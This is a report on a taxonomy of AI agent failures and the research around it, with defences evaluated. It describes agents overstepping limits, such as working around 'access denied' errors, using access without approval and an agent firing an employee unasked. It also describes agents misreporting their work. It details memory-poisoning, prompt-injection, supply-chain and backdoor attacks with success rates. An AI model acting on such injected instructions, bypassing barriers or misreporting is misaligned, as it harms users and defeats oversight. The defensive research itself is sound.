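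Insufficient isolation means that an agent's actions reach systems outside its intended scope. The team's example is an agent that solves problems by writing and running code. An attacker gets it to write a program that queries an internal database, and the query works because nothing separates the place where the code runs from the company's other systems. A chatbot can write the same program, but someone would have to run it.

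In the resource exhaustion scenario, one agent reviews the other agents' work, and an attacker's request makes the system call this reviewer 100,000 times. A human reviewer would have stopped long before that. The calls use up the reviewer's token quota, so other users can't get their work done. Web services have limited repeated requests for years, so this is probably the easiest of the 17 failures to prevent, provided someone thinks to limit calls between agents too.

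Excessive agency, the broadest of the five failures, arises when developers give an agent too little direction or set its limits too loosely. OpenAI measured something close to this by placing models in realistic workplace applications, such as email and sales software, and giving them ambiguous instructions, confusingly similar files and complicated permissions. Each task had a safe solution, but GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. On the measure for unauthorised transactions, the rates were 38.0% and 6.8%.

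OpenAI then gave the models its products' default policy, which lists when they must stop and ask the user. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell to 7.4% and Astra's to 4.3%, but Astra's rate of data leaks stayed at about 4.5%. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates in everyday use should be lower. But the failures came from ordinary office confusion, without an attacker like those in the injection tests.

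A second test examined how models respond to a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. Most of these cases were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its usual outside controls, many of which would plausibly have stopped the attempts. Still, a developer who expects an agent to stop at "access denied" is relying on the model's judgement. OpenAI also acknowledges that Astra sometimes uses privileged access without clear approval during engineering work, or gives automated processes more permissions than they need.

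### People who can't supervise

Approval steps are supposed to catch such actions. Bryan and colleagues write that an attacker can bypass these steps by exploiting a software flaw or by getting a person to approve something harmful, for example after so many requests that the person stops reading them. They expected agents to ask for approval less often than earlier systems and to save it for important actions, so each bypass would matter more. In Microsoft's later tests of deployed agents, testers exploited this failure more consistently than any other.

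A person can also read every request carefully and still approve something harmful. In the scenario for insufficient intelligibility, an agent is about to send a sensitive document to several addresses. It asks permission to send an email without giving the recipients or the content. The user agrees, and the document goes to people who should not have it. Nobody attacked the system, and the company could truthfully say that the user had consented. The taxonomy files this under safety and the bypass under security, but in both cases the user can't tell from the request what will happen.

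A lack of accountability becomes visible only afterwards. In the team's example, a company uses an agent to help decide annual rewards. Some employees sue for discrimination, and the court proceedings require the company to explain its decisions. The company can't, because the system never recorded how it reached them, so there is no way to prove the rewards were fair even if they were.

Keeping records does not fully solve this. Dziemian and colleagues point out that most agent interfaces already show a history of tool calls, but that its length and complexity make it very hard to inspect. Most users read only the final answer, so they can miss an attack that leaves no clue there, even though the evidence is in the log.

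### When the model is simply wrong

A chatbot's hallucination usually does harm only if the user believes it, but an agent can act on its own hallucinations. In Microsoft's scenario, an agent runs a laboratory experiment with robotic tools and needs the melting point of a material. It invents a figure that is too high, heats the material to that temperature and damages the equipment. A chemist who got the same number from a chatbot might have looked it up before using it, or noticed that it was implausible.

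An agent can also be wrong about its own work. OpenAI selected coding tasks likely to make models misreport their work, for instance by claiming to have finished or checked something when they had not. Sol misreported four times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting. In another test, a task needed a web search but the search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI treats both as tests of deception, while Bryan and colleagues would presumably count many such cases as hallucination. The distinction makes little difference to the user, because either way the report they rely on to check the agent is false.

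A model can misinterpret an instruction even when it has all its facts right. For example, a user discussing one record in a database table tells an agent to "get rid of it", meaning the record, and the agent deletes the whole table. People often misunderstand each other this way too, but a colleague would probably have asked before deleting a table. A chatbot would have written out a command, which the user could have read before running it.

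### Harm through the relationship

The last three failures depend more on memory and personalisation than on tools. They develop over many conversations, so testing a single task is unlikely to reveal them.

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment, such as a viewer's feelings for a television personality. In the team's scenario, a vulnerable person talks to a personalised agent every day and falls in love with it. The provider then changes the system, which resets the agent's personality, and the user feels this as a loss. A routine update can therefore hurt someone even if it improves the product. OpenAI also treats emotional reliance as a safety problem in ordinary chat. It tests models in long conversations with simulated users and reports that Astra did better than Sol. These tests can't show whether a real person becomes attached over several months.

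Bias amplification can start with the user. For example, if a user repeatedly expresses misogynistic views, an agent can store them as information about that user and, over time, begin to promote the same views back to them. A model without memory would start each conversation afresh. In a system with several agents, a biased agent can also influence the others. The usual test for bias, putting the same questions to a newly started model, would miss both effects.

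User impersonation means that an agent passes for a person without disclosing that it is an AI. Criminals could use this for phishing, but in the team's scenario, a company gives each employee an agent that poses as them and arranges their meetings. A new colleague thinks they are talking to a real person and tells the agent something important. Handling such information is not part of the agent's job, so nothing happens. This can occur even if the agent says nothing false.

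### The dismissed employee

Bryan and colleagues illustrate excessive agency with a case that involves several of these failures. A company sets up an agent to help managers with personnel problems and gives it access to every function of the HR system. A manager asks for advice on helping an underperforming employee. The agent concludes that the best solution is to dismiss the employee and, without consulting the manager, processes the termination and removes the employee from the company's systems.

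The agent's first failure was misreading the request. The manager wanted advice so they could help the employee, but the agent treated the message as a problem to solve. This is a misinterpretation of instructions, much like the case of the deleted table.

The agent could act on this misreading only because it had the dismissal function, which it didn't need to give advice. The company therefore broke the rule of least privilege. The entry "Incorrect permissions" partly fits. In many companies a manager can't dismiss someone without the HR department, and if that was true here, the agent had more permissions than its user. But the entry also describes an attacker who exploits that difference, and there was no attacker in this case.

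Then the agent acted without asking for approval. The missing approval step falls under excessive agency, because the taxonomy has no separate entry for it. The taxonomy's two entries on human approval cover bypassing an approval step and consenting to an unclear request. Neither applies here, because the system had no approval step and the agent never asked the manager.

More entries might apply, depending on details the scenario leaves open. If the agent relied on an invented fact about the employee's work, hallucination also applies. If a rival filled the feedback store with false complaints, the case began with a poisoned knowledge base. If the employee sues and the company can't reconstruct the agent's reasoning, the company also has an accountability failure.

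The classification also makes it easy to overlook the person who was harmed. The taxonomy puts excessive agency under security, and its list of effects defines "user harm" as harm to the person using the agent. In this case the user was the manager, and the person who lost their job may never have known that the agent existed.

A company that recorded only "excessive agency" would probably respond by telling the agent more firmly that its job is to advise. That might prevent this mistake from recurring, but the agent would still have the dismissal function, and an instruction hidden in an employee's self-assessment could trigger it by prompt injection. Removing the function would stop both misreadings and attackers from causing a dismissal through the agent, but the agent could still misread a request and send the employee a formal warning. If the company added an approval step that asked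 only whether the agent may "update a personnel record", a busy manager might well click yes.

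## The memory-poisoning test on an email assistant

Memory poisoning is the only failure in the taxonomy that Microsoft's team illustrated with an experiment. An attacker's instruction or false fact stays in the agent's memory, so it can still do harm after the user deletes the email it came from. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) calls the failure "particularly insidious" because agents lack good checks on what an instruction means before they store it, recall it and carry it out.

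### One email and a false instruction

Bryan and colleagues built an email assistant with LangChain and LangGraph, frameworks for developing agents, and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each incoming email, the assistant could respond, ignore it or notify the user. It received one example of each case during setup.

The assistant's memory had three parts, named after types of human memory. Procedural memory holds the steps for tasks, such as scheduling a meeting. Episodic memory records past events, such as how the assistant handled an earlier request. Semantic memory stores facts, such as who is responsible for a project. The assistant had tools for reading and writing these memories and decided for itself when to use them.

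The test used 30 emails, ten for each of the three actions. The ten that called for a response were all about the company's internal code and its APIs, the interfaces through which programs communicate. The attacker sent the assistant one email before it received any of these.

That email looked like an ordinary work message but contained a false instruction for handling future emails about the company's code. The assistant stored the instruction in semantic memory, the part meant for facts, without asking the user whether it was genuine. When a harmless email about the code arrived later, the assistant searched its memory for background, found the instruction because it matched the topic, and forwarded the internal messages to an address outside the company. The attacker had no access to the assistant and did not need to send a second email.

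In the first round, the attack succeeded for four of the ten emails about code. For the other six, the assistant replied without checking its memory. The team then changed the system prompt so that it told the assistant to search its memory before responding to any email and to save new information relevant to the user's work. After that, the assistant forwarded the emails more than 80% of the time.

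The poisoned memory had no noticeable effect on how well the assistant handled unrelated emails, so a user who judged it by its everyday work would have had no reason to suspect anything. In one version of the attack, the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its reply, which made the attack easy to spot. The team also produced a version that was much harder to notice.

### Why the more diligent assistant was easier to exploit

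Memory poisoning works only if the agent stores the attacker's content, retrieves it at the right moment and then acts on it. In the first round, the assistant usually failed to retrieve it. This accidentally protected the company, but an assistant that doesn't check its memory also misses genuine information, such as a changed deadline. The new system prompt corrected this fault, so the assistant retrieved the attacker's content more often, along with everything else in memory.

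A developer might easily make the same change just to get better replies. Nothing in the new prompt was unsafe in itself, but it was safe to use only if the memory contained nothing the user wouldn't want there, and the assistant could not verify that.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two newer agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, which they tested with the same language model in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. HERMES saves information more freely and loads its stored memory into every new session, while OpenClaw looks up memories only when the agent calls a search tool. Attackers got their content into memory in 67% of cases on HERMES and 34% on OpenClaw. Once stored, the content influenced a later session 65% of the time on HERMES and 17% on OpenClaw. The two systems differ in other ways too, so memory use may not explain the whole gap.

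### How much ten emails can establish

Only four of ten attacks succeeded in the first round, and with so small a sample, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of a proportion's uncertainty, runs from about 17% to 69%. If "more than 80%" means nine of the ten emails, the interval for the second round is about 60% to 98%. The two intervals overlap, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The increase itself is believable mainly because the team could see why the six earlier attacks had failed.

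These intervals cover only chance variation among similar emails. The experiment used one model and one assistant, and all ten relevant emails were on the same subject. The poisoned email also arrived before all the others, so the assistant had few other memories to retrieve instead of the false instruction. An assistant that has worked for a year has far more. Bryan and colleagues showed that the attack can work on a plausible design, but their percentages are weak evidence of how often it would succeed elsewhere.

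They also did not test any defences. Their two suggested remedies are based on what went wrong in the experiment, and the evidence on how well such remedies work comes from later studies.

### Newer models and fuller memories

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and most current models resist this kind of instruction better. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six recent models as office assistants in a 60-session simulation. Each model encountered 150 items planted in outside documents. When the models had no defence, these items later caused a wrong action in 2% of cases for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 93% for Llama 4 Maverick.

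A third of the items were standing instructions to copy material to an outsider, much like the one in Microsoft's test. They never worked on four of the six models, but they worked 30% of the time on GPT-6 Luna and 96% of the time on Llama 4 Maverick. Claude Sonnet 5.5's zero is less certain than the other three because the model returned empty replies to 20 of these documents. Motwani counted those replies as saving nothing, but their cause is unknown.

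Attacks that planted false facts succeeded more often. When a document supplied a detail the user had never given, such as a company's bank account, the attack worked 44% to 100% of the time on five of the models. These attacks are harder for a model to resist because an email assistant is supposed to remember a supplier's new account. The more cautious models also failed to save genuine information. GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight legitimate bank accounts it read about, and Haiku saved three.

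Motwani's planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the model. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tailored their attacks to requests that users were likely to make. They tested email and calendar assistants with five memory systems and four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and the older Llama 3.1 8B. Each assistant first processed a simulated working week, so its memory already had other content. The assistants stored about 98% of the attacks and acted on about 60%.

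The success of memory poisoning depends on the agent's memory system as well as its model. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark co-written by Giorgio Severi of the original case study, tested agents on long series of office, travel and banking tasks, with one piece of hostile text placed in the result of a tool call. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, a simple attack affected at least one later task in 15% to 46% of the series, depending on which of five memory systems the agent used. After an automated process improved the attack for each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

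Retrieving the attacker's content was no longer enough for the attack to succeed. A memory system called A-MEM returned that content in 90% of later tasks, but the agent carried out the attacker's aim in only about a quarter of those. With the improved attacks, the agent using A-MEM acted on almost half of the retrievals. In Microsoft's test, by contrast, all six failed attacks in the first round failed because the agent did not check its memory.

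Yang and colleagues also tested agents whose memory already held about 50 earlier conversations. This weakened the attack on every system. With one called Letta, the agent retrieved the hostile content in 8% of later tasks, down from 56%, and the attack never worked. The nearly empty memory in Microsoft's test therefore probably made its attack easier. But earlier conversations were not a reliable defence. With another system, Memora, the attack affected only 5% of later tasks but succeeded at least once in 45% of the task series.

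A poisoned entry can also multiply. An agent that follows its false instruction may save a record of what it did, and that record can lead the agent to do the same again. Yang and colleagues found such records in all five systems, so deleting the original entry may not end the attack.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Outside the laboratory, the clearest examples of memory poisoning come from advertising. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the user's AI assistant with a request already filled in. Along with a request to summarize the page, the text includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

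Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were all real businesses, in fields that included finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Free tools for building such buttons were already available, and their makers advertised them as a way to get more mentions from AI assistants.

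The figures cover attempts, and the results varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in its own assistant, Copilot. Still, the cases show that ordinary companies, not only criminals, have a motive to alter an assistant's memory. Someone who clicks such a button and asks for investment advice weeks later has little reason to connect the answer with the button.

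Security researchers have reported more serious weaknesses. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) draws on cases from Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror. In its simplified example, the assistant reads a shared document with hidden instructions and does nothing unusual at first. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, the assistant changes its memory, and the attacker starts receiving updates to the user's schedule. Dash and colleagues cite other cases involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications.

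### Authenticated memorisation

Bryan and colleagues' first remedy is authenticated memorisation, where the assistant can't change its memory without external authentication or validation. In their experiment, the assistant could have asked the user before saving the new instruction about code emails. An attentive user would probably have refused.

Taken literally, the rule covers every memory update, so the user would also have to approve each new deadline and phone number and might soon click yes without reading. Another difficulty, Microsoft points out, is that assistants usually update their memory in the background, when the user isn't in a conversation.

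Motwani tested a less intrusive version. The software labels each memory with its source and treats anything from an outside document as untrusted. The agent can still use an untrusted memory to help with a draft, but can't use it to pay someone or send data until the user confirms it. Motwani compared this rule with a weaker defence that showed the model the labels and let it decide.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Labels only | Labels enforced | Requests completed without asking the user: no defence | Labels only | Labels enforced |
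|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

The last three columns count only correct results from runs without an attacker, to show how the defence affects normal use. With enforcement, the user had to answer one question for each outside fact the agent relied on, such as a supplier's new bank account. The software then stored the answer as the user's own statement and did not ask again. An assistant that deals with many new suppliers would therefore ask more often than one that works with the same few.

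Labeling memories as trusted or untrusted without enforcing the labels often led the assistant to ask the user more questions. The software regularly merged memories on the same topic, and the user's answer took on the untrusted label of the older entry. With careful models, the assistant then asked for the same detail again. Enforcing the labels kept trusted and untrusted memories separate.

Enforcement still depends on the user's answers. The successful attacks on Llama occurred because the simulated user approved one bad request in ten. When that user approved half of them, the success rate rose to 15%. The simulated user also always knew the right answer, but a real user might look up the account number in the same malicious email and confirm it.

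A record of sources also makes it easier to clean up after an attack. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted item. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the planted items that the models had saved were still in memory, because the agent's notes did not record their sources, while none remained with labels. Motwani did not measure how much legitimate information was removed along with the planted items.

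A memory can be false even when its source is known. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a digital signature on an entry proves only that an authorised component wrote it. If an attacker takes over a plugin that is allowed to write to memory, the plugin's false entries carry valid signatures. The "Summarize with AI" buttons cause a similar problem. Their planted request reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, so a system that trusts all user input would probably accept it.

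Microsoft 365 Copilot now uses automated checks. It removes suspected prompt injections before saving a memory, compares each explicit memory update with what the user wanted, and logs updates so that a company's security staff can investigate them. These checks don't require questioning the user, but Microsoft gives no figures for how many attacks they stop.

### Contextual validation

The other remedy, contextual validation, takes effect when the assistant retrieves a memory. The system checks whether the memory is relevant and accurate before the assistant can act on it.

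Checking only whether a memory was relevant would not have stopped Microsoft's attack, because the false instruction concerned emails about code and the assistant retrieved it when such emails arrived. To reject the instruction, the system would have needed a record, made when the assistant stored it, of whether the user had approved it. Contextual validation therefore works best with authenticated memorisation. *SMSR* (2026) makes a similar argument mathematically, concluding that a fixed filter that looks only at a memory's content can't guarantee protection against an attacker with unlimited attempts to adapt.

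Accuracy is even harder to check. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plainly worded false statements to an agent's memory, such as a wrong number of music playlists. These statements made up 1.2% of the memory and reduced the share of questions the agent answered correctly from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in another test rejected none of the 360 false statements. The filter ran when the agent saved them, but a check at retrieval would have the same difficulty unless it could consult another source, because nothing in the sentence about playlists shows that the number is wrong.

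Karunanidhi also tried ranking memories by how far the system trusted their source. A strong preference for trusted sources raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a test where most of the untrusted material was harmless. But when the correct answers came from outside sources, the system excluded them all, and accuracy fell to 4%. An email assistant would often have this problem, because much of the information it needs arrives in other people's emails.

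Torres and colleagues got better results by using language models to check each memory twice, before the assistant saved it and again when the assistant retrieved it. With the strictest settings, the average success rate of attacks fell below 12% for three of the four models and to 20% for Llama 3.1 8B. In most cases the assistants lost little of their usefulness, though with Llama the checks also blocked many legitimate memories. The attackers in this test did not know about the defence, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

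More complicated attacks are one reason for caution. *MemPoison* (2026) found that existing checks on entries being saved were much less effective when the harm came from a combination of entries, or when an entry stayed inactive until a particular situation arose. Filters are also hard to tune. In tests on agents that work with health records, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that a filter could block every entry if it was too strict and miss subtle attacks if it was too lenient.

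Such checks can require little extra computation. In *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026), a language model judged every memory that an agent retrieved in ordinary conversations without an attacker. This used 3.0% more tokens and had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the answers. But the check withheld at least one memory for 15% of the questions, and a review of 50 rejected memories found good reason to reject only two. The model saw each memory without the question or the original conversation, so a check with more context might make fewer mistakes. A wrongly rejected memory may not matter when an agent only answers questions, but an agent that sends emails could share a client's files if the missing memory is the user's rule against doing so.

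## What Microsoft changed after a year of testing deployed agents

In June 2026, Microsoft added seven failures to the 27 in the first version of its taxonomy. It gave four reasons: the open-source agent OpenClaw had spread faster than security specialists could prepare for, researchers had found many vulnerabilities in MCP software, agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into everyday use, and Microsoft's red team had a year of results from attacking deployed agents.

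### Checking the OpenClaw figures

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people run on their own computers. According to Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026), it connects a language model to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and gives the model access to the owner's files, email, calendar and web browser. The model can also run commands on the computer, so an injected instruction could affect almost anything the owner can access.

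Microsoft says OpenClaw launched in January 2026 and credits it with more than 336,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code, and more than 2,100 agents within 48 hours of release. But according to Adversa AI, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released the program in November 2025, and it became popular in January. The 48 hours therefore probably began when its popularity surged. The number of stars must be a later total, since Adversa AI counted about 145,000 after the first weeks of popularity, and the security company AISLE counted 200,000 when it reported on its own search for flaws. A star works like a bookmark, so it shows interest in a program but not that anyone runs it.

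Microsoft also cites an audit that found 512 vulnerabilities soon after OpenClaw's launch. Admin By Request gives the same total but adds that only eight were critical. Microsoft highlights one vulnerability that let an attacker run commands on a user's computer after a single click. OpenClaw's developers released a fix within a day of the first report.

Other counts differ widely. AISLE put the number of disclosed vulnerabilities at 73, while the tracking service stack.watch has listed 638 for 2026. A raw total is also a poor measure of danger. *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser, describes an AI-powered search of more than 19,000 open-source MCP server projects, in which only 4.1% of the flaws the AI identified were exploitable. The share for OpenClaw could be quite different, but the result is a good reason not to assume that all 512 findings are exploitable.

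Two of Microsoft's other figures are more worrying because they describe actual leaks and attackers. In the first week, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking passwords or access keys, and OpenClaw's plugin marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, including some that posed as trading bots and stole credentials. Microsoft doesn't say how many people installed the plugins.

### MCP software and agents that use a screen

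In 2025, the public CVE catalogue, which gives each known software vulnerability a number, gained 99 entries for MCP-related software. *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis* summarises a study by Arve Kjoelen, a former security chief at McAfee, who examined all 99. These vulnerabilities tended to be more severe than those in other software, including other AI software. About 60% were command injections, in which a program passes text from outside to the operating system, which executes it.

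That is an old kind of flaw, closely related to SQL injection, and programmers know how to prevent it. The 99 entries are good evidence that developers wrote a lot of MCP software carelessly, but weaker evidence for the MCP failure that Microsoft added to its taxonomy, which mostly concerns text that misleads the model rather than mistakes in ordinary code.

Some agents look at an image of the screen, then click and type as a person would. They can use programs that have no other interface, but they also encounter the fake buttons and misleading pages that fraudsters design for people. The first version of the taxonomy had no entry for these agents.

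### Tools that carry instructions

An attacker who can't break into a company may be able to tamper with something it installs. In this kind of attack, called a supply-chain attack, the attacker traditionally adds malicious code. In agentic supply chain compromise, as Microsoft defines it, the attacker instead adds instructions in ordinary language to a plugin, an MCP server, a prompt template or another external component the agent uses.

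Suppose a company installs a currency converter from a public registry. Its results are correct and its code is clean, but its description also contains an instruction about the company's invoices. The model reads each tool's description to decide when and how to use the tool, so it may follow that instruction even in a task that has nothing to do with currencies.

This entry extends the older one on compromised tools, in which the attacker changed a plugin's code. Microsoft calls the new failure novel because attackers had no such route until agents began reading tool descriptions from public registries.

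The new entry on MCP and plugin abuse extends the same older entry, which Microsoft wrote before these protocols became standard. It covers misleading tool descriptions, instructions a server sends while the agent is working, and attacks on the trust the protocol assumes between the agent and its servers. A malicious server can also change how the agent uses a trusted one. For example, the currency converter's description could affect how the agent uses the company's own accounting tool, because the model reads both descriptions together.

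The two entries overlap, and the currency converter belongs in both. One way to separate them is to use "supply chain" for how a bad component gets into the system and "MCP abuse" for what it does once the agent is connected to it. That would at least send each problem to the right team, since one team usually approves new software and another monitors it in use.

### How goal hijacking differs from agent compromise

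In goal hijacking, an attacker changes the agent's ultimate goal, without taking over the agent itself, through instructions that look like part of the task. A scenario in Microsoft's research on planted recommendations is easy to adapt as an example.

A finance chief asks an agent to compare three cloud providers and recommend the best one for the company. One provider's product guide contains a passage that looks like advice on making such comparisons but makes the agent search for reasons to choose that provider. The agent reads the price lists, checks the contract terms and writes a well-organised report, using only the tools it is supposed to use. But it is no longer trying to find the best provider, and the company may sign a multi-year contract because of its report.

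The hijacked agent still has its original model, instructions and permissions. If the finance chief repeated the comparison in a new session without the product guide, the agent would probably give an honest answer, unless it had saved the bad advice to its memory. In agent compromise, the attacker would have changed the agent's own instructions or replaced its model, and would still control the agent in the new session. The agent's guardrails might no longer hold, and its next task, perhaps checking an expense claim, would be at risk too.

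Goal hijacking is also different from giving an agent false facts. If the guide had only understated the provider's prices, the agent would still have been looking for the best offer, and someone could have corrected the report by checking the prices. After goal hijacking, every fact in the report may be true, so the finance chief would have to notice what the agent left out or how much weight it gave each point.

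The first version already covered much of this under agent misalignment, which Bryan and colleagues listed as an effect of other failures. Microsoft said it made the change because the entry on agent compromise had not clearly separated how an attacker gains influence from what the attacker wants the agent to pursue. The distinction is useful, but the revised list contains both methods and aims. The product guide, for example, involves both indirect prompt injection, a method, and goal hijacking, an aim, so two teams could record it differently.

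Session context contamination can have a similar result without any instruction. An agent accumulates material over a long task, and an attacker adds something early on that biases its later reasoning. For example, a document at the start of a supplier review might mention that the supplier has already passed a security check. Many steps later, the agent treats this as settled and approves access to customer data. No safety control reacts because the document and each later step look harmless.

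This failure is closest to memory poisoning. The main difference is that contaminated context normally disappears when the session ends, while a poisoned memory stays. The boundary is not always clear, since an agent may save a summary of one session for use in the next.

### False authority, hidden text and revealing answers

In trust escalation between agents, a compromised agent gives a false identity or claims permissions it doesn't have, and the orchestrator accepts this as true. For example, an agent allowed only to read invoices could claim that it can also release payments. The orchestrator would then give it the payment task or make the payment on its behalf.

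Trust escalation extends two older entries, agent impersonation and incorrect permissions. In the impersonation scenario, the attacker added an impostor with a familiar name. In trust escalation, the agent may be the one it appears to be but misstate its permissions. Verifying each agent's identity would stop the impostor, but to stop the invoice agent, the orchestrator would also have to look up what that agent is allowed to do.

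In a visual attack on a screen-operating agent, the attacker puts instructions where the agent will process them but a person would see nothing suspicious. The instructions might be in text too small to read, in a part of the page outside the visible window, or inside an image. Microsoft writes that this failure has no meaningful precedent in the first version of the taxonomy. The delivery method is new, but the mechanism is still indirect prompt injection. A separate entry is mainly useful for testing, because a filter that checks only a page's text won't detect an instruction in an image, and a developer who tests only with documents and emails would never discover that.

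The seventh addition, capability disclosure, occurs when an agent reveals how it works. It may list its tools, describe the structure of its system instructions, or explain when it asks for human approval. This information helps an attacker choose a target and avoid the checks, whereas a chatbot that reveals its instructions mostly just embarrasses its maker. For instance, the multi-agent jailbreak in the first version required detailed knowledge of how the agents pass messages to one another.

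The first version has no close equivalent. It instead lists insufficient transparency as a failure, because users and courts need to know how an agent reached a decision. Developers can satisfy both entries by keeping full records for people with a right to see them and limiting what the agent tells everyone else. But users also have good reason to ask an agent what it can do and when it will ask permission, and an honest answer is hard to give without helping an attacker who asks the same question.

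### Supply-chain attacks since the revision

On 5 June 2026, the day after the revision came out, an attacker used a contributor's compromised account to add malicious files to one of Microsoft's code repositories. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that the files stole credentials when a developer opened the repository in certain coding tools, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response. In November, two malicious releases of Microsoft's software for building agents appeared on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. According to *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026), the releases stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and other services.

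Plugins have had similar problems. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that the firm AIR Security disclosed in September. Four major coding agents requested the version of a plugin that a marketplace had reviewed, but never checked that they had received that version.

These cases support Microsoft's decision to add a supply-chain entry, but they don't fit the entry's definition well. The harmful part of both attacks on Microsoft was code that stole credentials, not misleading language, and the same is true of the credential stealers in OpenClaw's marketplace. A developer who took the definition literally would look for misleading language in tool descriptions and could miss ordinary malicious code.

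A poisoned model is another supply-chain risk. Many developers download open-weight models, which anyone can run and modify, and some use versions that strangers have trained further. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can cause coding agents to run malicious code. Three of them also contributed to *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study by Northeastern University and Microsoft that measured such an attack. The researchers put a backdoor into two small open-weight models, so that a hidden trigger in something the agent read would make it carry out the attacker's command.

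The attack succeeded in up to 96.2% of trials on unfamiliar code repositories. Without the trigger, the models almost never carried out the command, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The backdoor also worked in two coding tools that the researchers had not used to create it, though less often, with average success rates between 37% and 77%. Further training on harmless tasks did not remove it.

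After that training, the smaller model scored 35.6% on one of two coding benchmarks, compared with 31.0% for the original model. Someone choosing by that score alone could therefore pick the poisoned model. On the other benchmark it scored slightly lower than the original, and the larger model scored lower than its original on both.

The attack required a lot of poisoned data. The backdoor never worked in unfamiliar repositories when there was at most one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. An attacker who slipped a few poisoned examples into someone else's training set would probably have failed under these conditions. The danger comes mainly from attackers who train and publish their own models.

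That threshold applies to a late stage of training, when developers adapt a finished model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much lower threshold for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. When 0.1% of that text was poisoned, the attack succeeded about 92% of the time in the largest model tested, and it sometimes worked at 0.0005%. In a collection of a trillion words, 0.0005% is five million words, which one determined attacker could generate and publish.

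The taxonomy has no obvious category for a poisoned model. The first version excludes weaknesses that an agent inherits from its model, unless the agent adds something new. An agent with a poisoned model does add something, because its tools turn the model's hidden behaviour into actions. The case resembles agent compromise, in which an attacker may replace the model, but here the developer installs the attacker's model voluntarily.

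### What the red team found

Microsoft's testers bypassed human approval more consistently than they exploited any other failure. Several of their attacks started from outside content and caused serious harm, such as data theft, with no human action after the agent was started.

Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning were also frequent, and the testers often combined them. The experiment on the email assistant had already shown that this was possible, and the year of testing showed that it also works on deployed agents.

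Session contamination was very effective and hard to detect. Detecting it required examining the agent's behaviour over the whole session, which most of the systems could not do.

Capability disclosure helped enable many of the most damaging attacks, and testers often only had to ask the agent about itself. This weakens the common reassurance, given by both Dziemian and colleagues and Anthropic, that real attackers usually know less than the attackers in their tests. If an agent describes its tools and checks to anyone who asks, real attackers can learn much of what the test attackers knew.

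The results largely match what Microsoft expected. The testers often found three of the four failures that Pete Bryan had told Lemos were the more immediate challenges. The announcement gives no frequency for the fourth, agent compromise, or for the other nine novel failures. The results therefore most strongly confirm problems that the first version classed as already known.

It is unclear how strong that confirmation is. In the announcement, Microsoft describes frequencies as "high" or "very high" but doesn't give the number of tests, the number of successes or a list of systems. Nine successes in ten attempts on three similar assistants would count as very high, but would be weak evidence about a coding agent from another company. The results may also reflect what the testers chose to try. If they attacked the approval step in every test and tried a visual attack in only a few, they would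 have had far more chances to show that approval fails.

The evidence for the seven additions is also uneven. Microsoft writes that a year of data justified including them, but it describes test results for only two of them, session contamination and capability disclosure. Published vulnerabilities and real attacks support the entries on supply chains and MCP, at least if one reads those entries broadly. Tests outside Microsoft give some support to the entry on visual attacks, since Anthropic found Claude Fable 5.1 most vulnerable when it controlled a screen. The best public evidence for trust escalation is probably Microsoft Research's experiment with three fake agents. Goal hijacking has the least separate evidence, partly because most cases would also count as prompt injection.

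Outside testers could fill some of these gaps. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, July 2026) presented Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities, researchers and regional experts. Results from several independent groups would be more convincing than one company's summary, provided the groups publish how many attacks they tried and how many failed.

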